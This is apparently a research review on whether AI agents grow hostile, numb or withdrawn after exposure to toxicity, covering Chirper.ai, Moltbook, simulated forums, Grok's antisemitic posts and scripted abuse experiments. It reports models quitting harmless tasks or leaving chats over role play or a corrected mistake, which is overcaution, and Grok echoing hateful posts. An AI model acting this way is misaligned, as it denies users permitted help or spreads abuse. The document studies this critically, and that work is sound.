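STRR = b / (a + b)

The study compared two rates for each agent. The first is the share of toxic posts that received a toxic comment from the agent, and the second is the share of the agent's toxic comments that it wrote under harmless posts. The two rates had a strong negative correlation across agents (−0.814). Coppolillo and colleagues concluded that some agents mainly react to toxicity while others produce it on their own.

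Part of this correlation is built into the formulas, because increasing *a* raises the first rate and lowers the second. Suppose each of three agents has commented on 10 toxic posts and 100 harmless ones, and has written 4 toxic comments on the harmless posts.

| Toxic comments on toxic posts | ITRR | STRR | Share of harmless posts given a toxic comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 4% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 4% |
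| 6 | 60% | 40% | 4% |

The spontaneous rate falls by half from the first agent to the third, although all three are equally likely to write a toxic comment under a harmless post. They differ only in how they respond to toxic posts.

Agents with very few toxic comments make the pattern stronger. If an agent has written only one toxic comment, its spontaneous rate is 100% and its influence-driven rate is zero when the comment was on a harmless post, while its spontaneous rate is zero and its influence-driven rate is above zero when the comment was on a toxic post. Two agents with identical tendencies could therefore have spontaneous rates of 0 and 100% by chance.

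Some agents may really be more reactive and others more spontaneous. Researchers could test this by replacing the spontaneous rate with the share of harmless posts that receive a toxic comment (the last column of the table), because that rate and the ITRR are calculated from separate counts. If persona is the main influence, agents that are often toxic toward harmless posts should also often be toxic toward toxic ones, and the two rates would be positively correlated.

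"Spontaneous" is also too strong a word for these comments. An agent might reply to a harmless post with an insult because of something it read earlier. Coppolillo and colleagues' first abstract called a substantial fraction of the toxicity spontaneous and "independent of exposure". Their revised abstract omits this statement, and they acknowledge in the paper that earlier exposures they could not observe may have caused some of the toxicity.

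It is also uncertain how much toxicity appears under harmless posts. Coppolillo and colleagues report that most toxic comments responded to toxic posts, but Zhu and colleagues found that only 16.6% of 207,045 abusive comments were on abusive posts. The studies used different classifiers, thresholds and languages, so each could be right by its own definition. Still, toxic posts could have directly provoked a much smaller share of the toxic comments in Zhu and colleagues' data.

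### Measuring the risk of each comment

In Zhu and colleagues' data, on average 16.7% of the comments under an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0% under other posts. These are proportions, so unlike the cumulative curves, they do not rise simply because an agent writes more. Abusive comments were also slightly closer in meaning to the post above them when that post was abusive. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agents were partly parroting what they had just read.

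That would be an immediate response to the current post, more like priming or imitation than a loss of sensitivity. It could also reflect selection, since agents with abusive personas may favour abusive posts. Either way, the comparison does not show whether the fiftieth abusive post has more effect than the first.

A simple way to test for an effect of accumulated exposure would be to compare comments 1 to 20 with comments 81 to 100 for every agent that wrote at least 100. The same agents would appear in both groups, so differences in persona could not produce the result. If accumulated exposure matters, the later comments should be toxic more often on equally toxic posts, and the increase should be larger for agents that met more toxic posts in between.

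A statistical model could use all the comments:

log odds of a toxic comment = αᵢ + βE + γS + δN

Here αᵢ is agent *i*'s baseline, which includes any lasting effect of its persona. *E* is the number of toxic posts it has already commented on, and *S* is the toxicity of the current post. *N* is the number of comments it has written so far, included because agents may change with time or activity regardless of what they read. β is the cumulative effect. If β were 0.01, fifty more toxic posts would multiply the odds of a toxic comment by about 1.65, which would raise a 3% risk to about 4.9%. If β were zero, cumulative exposure would have no effect of this kind, even if the published curve rose steeply.

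The model would also have to include the date and the underlying language model, in case the platform moved agents to a different one. Researchers could then check the result by adding the toxic posts that each agent encountered *after* making a given comment. Later posts can't have caused the comment, so if they predicted its toxicity as well as earlier posts did, the likely explanation would be that the agent was going through a hostile period or looking for hostile discussions.

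Splitting *E* by the age of the posts would help to separate priming from a longer-lasting change. If toxic posts from the past hour had a strong effect and those from earlier in the past month had none, that would suggest priming. The agent's own toxic comments also need a separate count. Hashemi and Macy report that each agent on the platform has a memory of its past posts and actions, so its old insults may return to its context even when the posts that provoked them do not.

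Coppolillo and colleagues have the timing and scores needed for much of this analysis, but it would still be observational. An experimenter who controls an agent's feed and memory can assign exposure at random.

### Do agents on Chirper.ai influence one another?

Hashemi and Macy studied social influence more broadly, using 7 million English posts by 32,000 active agents between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared agents' posts with their backstories, the initial prompts that give each agent a personality. The two became less similar over time. The platform includes the backstory in every prompt, so the drift did not happen because the backstory had disappeared from the agents' context.

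The posts of connected agents also became about six times more similar over a year. The same happened among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so similar backstories cannot explain the increase. Because agents tend to follow others that already resemble them, Hashemi and Macy measured similarity by how long two agents had been connected. Social influence would make similarity increase after the connection began.

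However, all the agents on the platform may have been changing in the same direction. Hashemi and Macy also found that a detector could identify the posts as AI-written more easily over time, which suggests a general change in style. Comparing connected and unconnected pairs of agents over the same period would show how much of the growing similarity depended on the connection. Hashemi and Macy describe their study as descriptive rather than causal.

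Backstories still seemed to matter more than neighbours for at least some attitudes. Hashemi and Macy predicted whether an agent's posts were favourable or hostile to humans. Predictions from the backstory alone scored 80.1 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, and adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours raised this to 83.3. For political leaning, the same addition raised the score from 64.2 to 69.2. These results concern attitudes, not toxicity, but the modest gains suggest that persona can remain a strong predictor even after an agent's posts have drifted from the wording of its backstory.

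If toxicity spread easily between connected agents, toxic agents should be concentrated in the same parts of the network. Hashemi and Macy measured this with assortativity, which is 0 when connections are unrelated to toxicity and 1 when agents connect only with others of the same type, toxic or non-toxic. When one toxic post was enough to classify an agent as toxic, assortativity was 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. When at least four toxic posts were required, it was 0.100, compared with 0.200 and 0.228 in the human networks. By another of their measures, the four-post threshold gave more connections between toxic and non-toxic agents than expected by chance.

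This weak clustering is evidence against strong contagion between followers. But Coppolillo and colleagues had found that who an agent follows is a weak guide to which posts it responds to, so hostility could spread through search results or trending posts without producing much clustering in the follower network.

### Monitoring exposure and reminding agents

Coppolillo and colleagues propose monitoring exposure as a simple safeguard, since it requires no access to a model's weights, training data or instructions. Platforms could log what agents encounter and quarantine those with unusually high exposure to toxicity. An agent could also keep a short summary of its own exposure and become more cautious once that exposure passes a set limit.

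A limit on the total number of toxic posts an agent has read would mostly catch busy agents. An agent with 1,000 comments, each with a 0.1% risk of being toxic, would exceed it long before an agent with 20 comments and a 30% risk. The share of an agent's recent comments that are toxic would be a better warning sign, and an operator who can score the posts an agent reads can also score its comments. Monitoring exposure would be useful if it gave a warning before the first toxic comment, but the study's predictions did not test that.

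The toxicity of the current post may be more useful than the running total. Zhu and colleagues found a difference between comments on abusive posts and comments on other posts, so a platform could check replies to abusive posts more carefully. But by their count, more than four-fifths of abusive comments appeared under posts that were not abusive, and these extra checks would miss them.

Hashemi and Macy tested a reminder in the prompt as another safeguard. They asked each of 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether it would share one of its old toxic posts again. Before asking, they told half of the agents to consider how the post could affect other people's emotions. These agents were 43% less willing to share it, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as a potential 42% reduction in harmful activity.

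The experiment measured what agents said they would do, not what they later posted. An agent might agree not to repeat an insult when asked, then write a new one in its next argument. The reminder also hinted at the desired answer. Still, adding that one sentence changed many answers, which suggests that a history of toxic posting had not left these agents unable to consider harm. To find out whether exposure had made them less likely to do so unprompted, researchers could give the same test, with and without the reminder, to agents that had seen many toxic posts and to otherwise similar agents that had seen few.

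## Does hostility spread between agents in other studies?

Studies of another agent-only platform, simulated forums and one deployed chatbot also report that hostility draws more hostility. An agent may write an insult because the message it is answering is insulting, because the rest of the discussion is hostile, or because what it read in earlier discussions has made it harsher, even toward a friendly stranger. Only the third would be an effect of cumulative exposure.

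### Conflict on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 for AI agents to post, comment and vote while people watch. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected its first month of activity, covering about 148,000 agents, a million posts and three million comments. They used a language model, GPT-5.1-nano, to label each text as conflictual or not. Insulting, confrontational or offensive language aimed at someone else counted as conflict, but disagreement alone did not.

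Feng and colleagues found that conflictual comments were more common after a conflictual post (13.7%, against 3.6% otherwise) and when the first comment was conflictual (25.9%, against 11.1%). They call this contagion, but most conflictual comments received no reply, and the replies were mostly neutral.

Both findings can be true because one is about how much hostility a post attracts and the other is about what happens to each hostile comment. Suppose a hostile post draws 100 comments, each from a different agent, and 14 of the comments are hostile. Even if nobody answers those 14, the post has attracted almost four times as much hostility as an ordinary one. Hostility can also raise the risk of more hostility while most replies are neutral, since a rate of 25.9% still leaves about three comments in four free of conflict.

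Feng and colleagues interpret the silence as avoidance, with agents disengaging from hostility instead of escalating it. If so, agents should ignore hostile comments more often than friendly ones, but the paper does not compare the two. Agents on Moltbook leave nearly everything unanswered. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied the site's first 40 days and found that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. They trace much of the agents' behaviour to a checklist that each agent's software fetches from Moltbook every 30 minutes and works through. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for checking replies to the agent's own posts, so an agent that never answered an insult may never have read it. However, adding the step made no visible difference in the first four days, so its absence may not have been the main cause of the silence.

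### Topics, owners and labels

A difference in topic could produce the figures for posts without any contagion. Suppose a tenth of threads are about heated topics, where 30% of posts and 17% of comments are conflictual. In the other threads, 1% of posts and 2.5% of comments are. Suppose also that within each kind of thread, the post has no influence on the comments. About 77% of conflictual posts then belong to heated threads, compared with 7% of other posts. The expected rates of conflictual comments are

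after a conflictual post: 0.77 × 17% + 0.23 × 2.5% ≈ 13.7%

after any other post: 0.07 × 17% + 0.93 × 2.5% ≈ 3.6%

These invented numbers reproduce the published result exactly, although no agent in the example reacts to a hostile post. Toxicity does vary greatly by topic on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 35.6% of political texts as toxic, compared with 0.5% of texts about technology. Politics made up 0.3% of the texts, so other heated subjects would have to account for most of any topic effect. Cheng and colleagues matched CNN.com threads by topic, but Feng and colleagues did not match theirs.

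Human owners are another possible cause, as they are on Chirper.ai. According to 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the files that determine what a Moltbook agent believes and how it communicates, and they can post directly through its account. 10a Labs cites an estimate that humans may influence most active accounts. If someone made several agents combative and had them comment on one another's posts, hostile comments would cluster under hostile posts.

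The labels are another source of error. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models' judgements with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku wrongly flagged 12% of harmless comments without the word "you", and 51% of those that contained it or a similar word at least four times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven language models tested had this bias, but GPT-5.1-nano was not tested. Replies address someone directly more often than opening comments do, so a biased model can find escalation where human raters find none. This might help explain why Feng and colleagues found more conflict in the comments that followed a first comment (11.1%) than in comments on posts in general (3.6%).

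However, the bias doesn't clearly inflate the estimate of contagion. In Yue's data, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments by the human labels, and 1.80 times as likely by Haiku's. On Moltbook, the ratios for conflict were about 3.8 after a hostile post and 2.3 after a hostile first comment. The figures are similar in size, but the definitions differ too much to tell whether agents or people are more reactive.

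### Toxic comments under harmless posts

Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured toxicity, in about 394,000 posts and 2.1 million comments. Human experts had labelled some 44,000 posts, and software gave every other text the same label as those closest to it in meaning. The "toxic" label applied to 3.1% of texts.

In the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 29.8% of toxic comments were on toxic posts, while 61.0% of safe comments were on safe posts. They conclude that toxicity often comes from the commenter and depends little on the post. But toxic texts were much rarer than safe ones, so each percentage should be compared with the rate expected by chance. Safe texts made up 39.2% of the total, so safe comments appeared on safe posts about 1.6 times as often as expected by chance. Toxic comments appeared on toxic posts nearly ten times as often as expected by chance.

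That second ratio is too high if toxic posts attract more comments than others do. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that negative posts on Moltbook received 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. If the same is true of toxic posts, about 10% of all comments would be on toxic posts, and the observed 29.8% of toxic comments on such posts would be roughly three times what chance predicts. The labelling method may also exaggerate the match between posts and comments, because a comment on the same subject as its post will often be close to the same labelled examples. Toxic posts still attracted more than their share of toxic comments, but about 70% of toxic comments appeared elsewhere. Most abusive comments on Chirper.ai were also on non-abusive posts.

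Ten of the 30,528 accounts wrote 20.5% of all the texts labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. Six of the ten had almost identical shares of harmful output, between 63.5% and 65.4%. One operator running several copies of an agent could produce this pattern, although the paper does not establish that this happened. Most of the ten rarely kept to the topic of the posts they commented on. Accounts like these expose other agents to more toxicity, but their own toxicity probably has little to do with what they read.

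Ben chaabane and colleagues studied negative sentiment, which includes sad news and complaints as well as insults, in records from late January to early May 2026. Of the replies to negative messages, 53.4% were neutral and 29.7% were negative, and the researchers describe the main pattern as neutralisation. But only 19.6% of all comments were negative. As with conflict, the most common reply was calm, although negative replies were more common than usual.

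### Simulated forums

In a simulation, researchers know exactly what each agent has read, and no outside owner can interfere. *Evaluating Online Moderation via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) describes a simulated forum of 30 agents with different personalities and backgrounds, run on an uncensored version of SOLAR-10B, a small open model. The toxicity of a reply correlated at 0.39 with the toxicity of the message it answered.

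The researchers then put the five most toxic agents in a forum with the least toxic one. The agents, including the mildest, became more toxic than they had been in the full group. They had no memory of earlier discussions, so this increase does not show that a hostile group gradually changes its members. When commenting, an agent received its profile, the message it was answering and the opening post of the thread.

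A fixed reaction to the current message can explain the result. Suppose an agent's reply has toxicity

t = 0.1 + 0.5s

where *s* is the toxicity of the message it is answering. In a group where messages average 0.2, its replies also average 0.2. In a group where messages average 0.6, its replies average 0.4. The agent's toxicity has doubled, but its rule for responding is the same as before, and its replies would return to 0.2 as soon as it rejoined the milder group.

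The correlation of 0.39 also depends partly on the instructions. The prompt, included in the extended version by Fidone and colleagues, tells agents to decide whether to use toxic language "based on your personality and the context of the thread". In preliminary tests, 8.12% of texts written with this kind of prompt were toxic enough to trigger moderation, compared with 0.03% when the prompt did not mention toxicity. Half of the discussion topics were also contentious, such as abortion and immigration, so a message and its reply could both be toxic because of their shared topic.

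The simulator's second run is a better test of influence because it repeats the first with only moderation added. In one example, a moderator's warning leads an agent to write a milder comment. Another agent, which received no warning, then replies more mildly than it had to the original comment. Topic and personality cannot explain the milder reply because they were held constant, so the change in the comment caused it. This is a single example and does not show the average effect.

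Hostility between agents does not always escalate as a thread grows. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) ran 30 simulations, each covering 30 days, of a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. Their agents had no memory of their own and saw at most three earlier messages when they opened a thread. Messages deeper in a thread were slightly more toxic (a correlation of 0.122), but this was because comments were more toxic than opening posts. When the researchers shuffled the depths at random, they got correlations just as large (p = 0.896). However, the average thread had only about 2.5 messages, which left little room for hostility to build up.

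The agents' assigned personalities mattered more. Agents with a greater assigned tendency toward toxicity wrote more toxic texts in all 30 simulations, and giving agents neutral personalities reduced average toxicity by 46.7%. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated crowd of 18 agents trying to hurry through a narrow gate. Up to four of them were angry provocateurs, and whether the others also became angry depended on their assigned temperament. Ordinary agents mostly became afraid instead, and fear rose from 30% with no provocateurs to 45% with four.

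### Agents that read a person's past posts

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, tested how a record of past behaviour in an agent's context affects its output. They had six language models imitate 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to tweets that those users had answered. It received only the user's political leaning in one condition, and the user's name, biography and 30 past tweets in the other.

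The real users wrote toxic replies about 5% of the time. Models given only a user's political leaning rarely did. Toxic replies were more common when the context included the user's past tweets, and Google's Gemini and Gemma models then wrote them more often than the real users did.

Nudo and colleagues also ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. A reply at the 80th percentile was at least as toxic as 80% of them. If a model had reproduced the user's usual range, its replies would have been spread evenly, with an average near the 50th percentile. Most models averaged higher. Replies from the Google models were spread fairly evenly but peaked sharply at the 100th percentile, where a reply is at least as toxic as the worst tweet in the prompt.

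Political arguments may bring out people's worst language, so some of this overshoot could come from the tweets the models were answering. Comparing the models' replies with the same user's real replies, ranked in the same way, would separate the effect of those tweets from the models' own tendency to overshoot. The models also received a name and a biography with the 30 tweets, and the experiment did not vary the tweets' toxicity while keeping the rest constant.

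More importantly for the comparison with people, the prompt presented the tweets as the agent's own past writing and told it to reply in keeping with its profile, so a toxic reply was partly following instructions. The experiment resembles an agent rereading its old insults more than one receiving insults from others. Still, it suggests that a few hostile posts saved in an agent's memory could lead it to write worse ones later.

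### The Grok episode

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company published an apology and an explanation late that Friday. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the opening. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model. The update was active for 16 hours and made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

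Willison (2025) quotes a more detailed part of the statement, in which xAI says it experimented with removing parts of Grok's instructions and identified three as responsible. The first was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The second was to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The third was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

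By xAI's own account, Grok echoed hateful posts because its instructions were to match their tone. That is closer to imitation than to priming or desensitisation, and it requires no earlier exposure. The update was active for 16 hours, but this doesn't measure how long Grok took to become hostile. The published passages also don't show how much each line contributed. The line about causing offence could have made Grok more hostile even in response to a mild post. Still, the episode shows that hostility can spread from people's posts to a widely used system when its instructions encourage it to match their tone.

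### Message, discussion or history

The table sorts the findings by what they measure.

| Study | Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | More conflict in comments on conflictual posts | Reaction to the current message |
| Feng and colleagues | More conflict after a conflictual first comment | Reaction to a message or its thread |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Toxic comments more common than chance predicts on toxic posts | Reaction to the current message |
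| Ben chaabane and colleagues | More negative replies to negative messages | Reaction to the current message |
| Fidone and colleagues | Correlation of 0.39 between message and reply | Reaction to the current message and opening post |
| Fidone and colleagues | Higher toxicity in a toxic group | Reaction to the group's current messages |
| Tomašević and colleagues | No escalation with depth | Change within a thread |
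| *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* | Spread of anger depends on temperament | Reaction to the current surroundings |
| Nudo and colleagues | More toxicity with past tweets in context | Effect of a supplied history of writing |
| xAI's statement on Grok | Echoing of hateful posts | Reaction to the current message and thread |

None of these studies follows individual agents from hostile encounters to later, unrelated conversations. Nudo and colleagues come closest, but their experiment gives the agent its history all at once, and that history consists of what the agent itself supposedly wrote. Ben chaabane and colleagues found little sign that negative posts influence the next day's comments. However, they used averages for the whole site, and the agents that read negative posts one day may not be the ones that comment the next.

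It is unclear whether Moltbook agents could carry hostility from one day to the next. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have no memory across sessions, but 10a Labs lists a memory file among the files that govern their behaviour. Only some owners may have set up memory that lasts between sessions. If so, exposure should have a lasting effect only on their agents, and it would be useful to compare these with agents that have no such memory.

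The Moltbook records are detailed enough to follow agents over time. Feng and colleagues did so, although their question was different: they measured how closely agents' posts and comments matched their descriptions. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Researchers could use the same method to compare each agent's rate of conflictual comments on calm posts before and after it took part in a hostile thread. An experiment would give stronger evidence, as it would for Chirper.ai. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that runs each simulated discussion twice, changing only whether one agent's instructions make it toxic or neutral.

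## Do models grow numb, hostile or withdrawn when abuse continues?

An agent on a social network can leave an insult unanswered, but a chat assistant normally has to reply to whatever its user writes. Researchers can also script the user's messages, so they know exactly what the model has read. The best evidence from such chats is about withdrawal. There is much less evidence on whether models come to judge abuse more mildly, and the main experiment did not measure whether they become hostile.

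### Five turns of abuse

In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmless tasks in coding, planning, writing and answering factual questions. Each conversation had five scripted user messages about the same task. The first was a neutral request, and the next four moved through frustration, insult, personal abuse and sustained abuse. The models saw the whole conversation so far before each reply. Each model went through eight scripts three times in English and three times in Chinese, for 48 conversations per model and 384 in all.

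Three other language models labelled every reply by majority vote. The strictest label, hard disengagement, required the assistant to say unconditionally that it would not continue, with no option to resume later. A reply that paused the work or stopped for now but left open the option to resume counted as soft withdrawal.

Hard disengagement appeared in none of the 384 replies at each of the first three turns, in 4 at the fourth turn and in 62 (16%) at the fifth. The rates were almost the same in the two languages but differed greatly between models. The table shows how many of each model's 48 final replies received each label.

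| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Offered further help | Worked on the task | Objected to the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
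| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |

Claude Fable 5 never ended a conversation for good, but it withdrew softly in 42 of 48 final replies and worked on the task in only 7. A user who needed working code would have got little more from it than from Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it still offered to help. Grok 4.5 kept working in 44 of its 48 final replies and usually also objected to the user's tone.

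The figures for hard disengagement are more reliable than those for soft withdrawal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the automatic labels' agreement with human coders was 0.836 for hard disengagement and between 0.64 and 0.68 for soft withdrawal. The labelling models also received only one message and one reply at a time, so they could have mislabelled replies that depended on earlier parts of the conversation.

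In some cases of hard disengagement, the model may have interpreted the user's message as a dismissal and complied, rather than reacting to abuse. Gemini's typical closing line was "Understood. I will leave the conversation here". "Understood" sounds like agreement, and the line doesn't comment on the user's behaviour.

The results also don't show whether any model became hostile. The labels had no category for returning an insult, and a reply that worked on the task while mocking the user would have counted as task work. Guey and colleagues have released all the replies, so other researchers could score them with a toxicity classifier.

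The tests took place in July 2026, and newer models have replaced several of those tested. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 among models released in September. On that test, Grok models went from the worst score to the best in 19 months. Reactions to abuse could change as quickly, so Grok 4.5's results may not apply to Grok 4.7.

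### Is the rise sensitisation?

The fifth message was always the harshest as well as the last, so a response that is absent for three turns and common by the fifth could reflect either sensitisation or the severity of that message. A model that ended 16% of conversations when it received a message as abusive as the fifth, and none when it received an ordinary complaint, would produce much the same figures even if earlier messages had no effect on it.

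Researchers could test whether models end conversations because the abuse continues or because it gets harsher. They could open some conversations with the harshest message. If it ended as many conversations as it does after milder abuse, the earlier abuse would not be needed to explain why models leave. In other conversations, they could repeat a single insult five times. If models left more often as the insult was repeated, rising severity could not be the reason.

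Four conversations reached hard disengagement, an unconditional ending, at the fourth turn. The script continued with worse abuse, but in three of the four the next reply no longer ended the conversation unconditionally. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they do not suggest a reaction that steadily strengthens.

Guey and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user stayed frustrated throughout but never insulted the assistant. Hard disengagement occurred in 1 of 64 final replies, compared with 11 of 96 for escalating abuse on the same two tasks. A long, unpleasant conversation therefore does not seem to be enough to make models leave. The comparison cannot show whether repeated insults have a growing effect, because it held the user's behaviour constant at frustration rather than abuse. The two conditions also differed in wording and in the amount of personal targeting,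 and the researchers treat the contrast as purely descriptive.

The experiment is even less informative about numbness. Claude Fable 5 objected to the user's tone in 47 of 48 final replies, so its objections had not disappeared by the fifth turn. But each message was harsher than the one before, so a model could have become less sensitive to any given insult and still objected more often.

### How real users become hostile

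Few real users follow a script that goes from politeness to sustained abuse in five messages. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from April to August 2023, mostly from a site where people compare chatbots. They used lists of word patterns to search for hostile language aimed at the assistant.

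In conversations with at least 12 user messages, the share of messages flagged for insults, threats and similar language rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. Both figures come from the same conversations, so the rise did not occur because calmer users left earlier. Pressure on the assistant, including attempts to override its rules, was most common in the first message (1.14%) and half as common in the second, which suggests that many users arrived with a prepared trick.

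The word patterns often flagged harmless text. A language model checked samples of the flagged messages and classified only 30% of those flagged as insults and 49% of those flagged as threats as genuine. The true rates are therefore probably lower, though the upward trend could still be real if the errors were equally common early and late in a conversation.

Users' hostility also persisted. The odds that a message was flagged were about 27 times as high if the user's previous message had been flagged, after adjustment for several other factors. Users were also hostile more often after the assistant apologised (3.16% of messages, against 1.66% otherwise). The apology may not be the cause, because apologies tend to follow mistakes, which annoy people anyway. In the analysis that also took the user's earlier hostility into account, the odds of hostility were only about 25% higher after an apology.

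These patterns make ordinary chat logs poor evidence about the effect of cumulative exposure. Users who send ten insults probably differ from users who send one, and the model's own replies may have helped provoke some of the insults. Scripted conversations avoid both problems because the user's messages stay the same whatever the model writes.

### Models that can end a conversation

The replies in the experiment by Guey and colleagues only announced an ending, and the user could keep typing. Some products let the model close the conversation. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes an early case, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which was instructed to stop responding and end the conversation if a confrontation with the user arose. People complained that it did so too often. In Auren, a personal-growth app built on Claude, the model can also block a user for a period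 it selects, though permanent blocks tend to follow only abuse or serious violations of the app's terms.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (August 2025) announced that two models in the company's consumer chat service had a similar ability to end conversations. Anthropic developed it mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare that matters morally, which it stressed is highly uncertain. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic has told Claude not to use the ability when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

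Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. According to Ensign and colleagues, the instructions given to Claude Opus 4 also require an explicit warning first. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to trigger the feature, but the model continued the conversation. The result fits Anthropic's statement that the feature is for extreme cases, though one attempt cannot show how often it works.

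Claude's instructions require several attempts at redirection and a warning before it ends a chat, so endings will cluster after many abusive messages. This pattern in the chat records is not by itself evidence of sensitisation, because Claude could follow its instructions perfectly while each insult affected its replies no more than the last.

Ensign and colleagues tested how often models leave a conversation when given the option. They had three open models reply to each user message in real conversations between people and ChatGPT models, and gave the three models a way to leave. Depending on the model and the method, the models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations. The researchers put the realistic range lower, at 0.06% to 7%, partly because models left more often when the earlier replies in the conversation came from a different model.

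Models left conversations for many reasons besides abusive users, including disgusting topics, requests for role play and, in one model's case, a user correctly pointing out its mistake. Leaving is therefore a poor measure of sensitivity to abuse unless researchers know what prompted it. Leaving also differs from refusing a request, since prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards made two models refuse less but leave more.

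The same study does not show what happens as abuse accumulates. Its purpose-built test set, BailBench, contains only single messages and has no category for abusive users. Ensign and colleagues say that cases where users become more hostile over time still need study.

### Welfare assessments

Anthropic's decision followed a pre-release welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported that the model strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed a "pattern of apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations. These reactions arose mainly when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after Claude had repeatedly refused.

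This is the closest a welfare assessment comes to addressing repeated abuse. But the announcement combines abuse with requests for dangerous or illegal material, and a model trained to refuse such requests may try to leave for that reason alone. It also doesn't report how often the model reacted this way after the first, second or fifth abusive message, so it does not establish whether the reaction grew with repetition or was equally strong after any sufficiently abusive message.

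Later assessments include interviews in which models answer questions about their situation. Anthropic published one such assessment in the system card, or long report, that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview. According to an online summary, *Section 5*, the model's most consistent concerns included the lack of a tool for ending conversations in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos* reports that the later Mythos 5 expressed a wish to be able to end interactions with abusive users, which it can already do.

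Such answers are stated preferences, and they may reflect what the model learned to write about itself in training. They are separate from any internal representation of emotion, and a model could express the same wish before reading any insults. No welfare assessment from 2025 or 2026 appears to track a model's reactions across successive abusive messages of constant severity.

### Do models come to rate toxic text more mildly?

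Numbness would be easier to detect in ratings than in conversation. One copy of a model could read 50 toxic comments and another 50 harmless ones of similar length, then both could rate how toxic the same new insults are. Lower ratings from the first copy would be evidence of evaluative desensitisation. A comparable test for human moderators would have them rate the same posts in their first week and a year later. The model experiment would take little compute, but none seems to have been published.

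The study closest to this question is *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), which tested whether a model's earlier verdicts affect its next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether computer code was ready for use, whether a meal was healthy and whether a forum comment was appropriate. Each test item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their verdicts. The earlier verdicts were nine-tenths "no" in some histories, nine-tenths "yes" in others and evenly split in the rest.

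For forum comments, the earlier verdicts shifted the answers by only 0.12 standard deviations on average, and the 95% confidence interval just included zero (−0.23 to 0.01). Across all three areas, the shift was about twice as large for items the model had been very unsure about as for items it had always answered the same way. If a similar effect applies to toxicity, it should appear for borderline remarks before it appears for death threats.

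Five earlier items shifted the answers about as much as fifty did. If models grew numb gradually, the shift should increase with exposure, at least until it reached a limit. However, Temkit did not test fewer than five items, so a rapid change could have been complete by then. In a closer look at how two models judged code, Llama 3.2 3B did shift further between five and fifty items.

The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit describes it as a move toward "no", which for forum comments would mean stricter moderation. But the paper's formula measures the change in the probability of "no" after mostly negative histories, and the average over the three areas is −0.113. If the formula is right, "no" became about 11 percentage points less likely, which would mean greater leniency. Numbing predicts greater leniency, so stricter moderation would count against it. Even if moderation did become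 more lenient, a run of bad items would not be the obvious cause, because evenly split histories produced nearly the same change (−0.101).

The history also contained verdicts as well as comments, so the design can't separate their effects. A model that has just written "no" nine times may repeat that answer regardless of how offensive the comments were. Showing the same comments without verdicts would isolate the effect of reading them.

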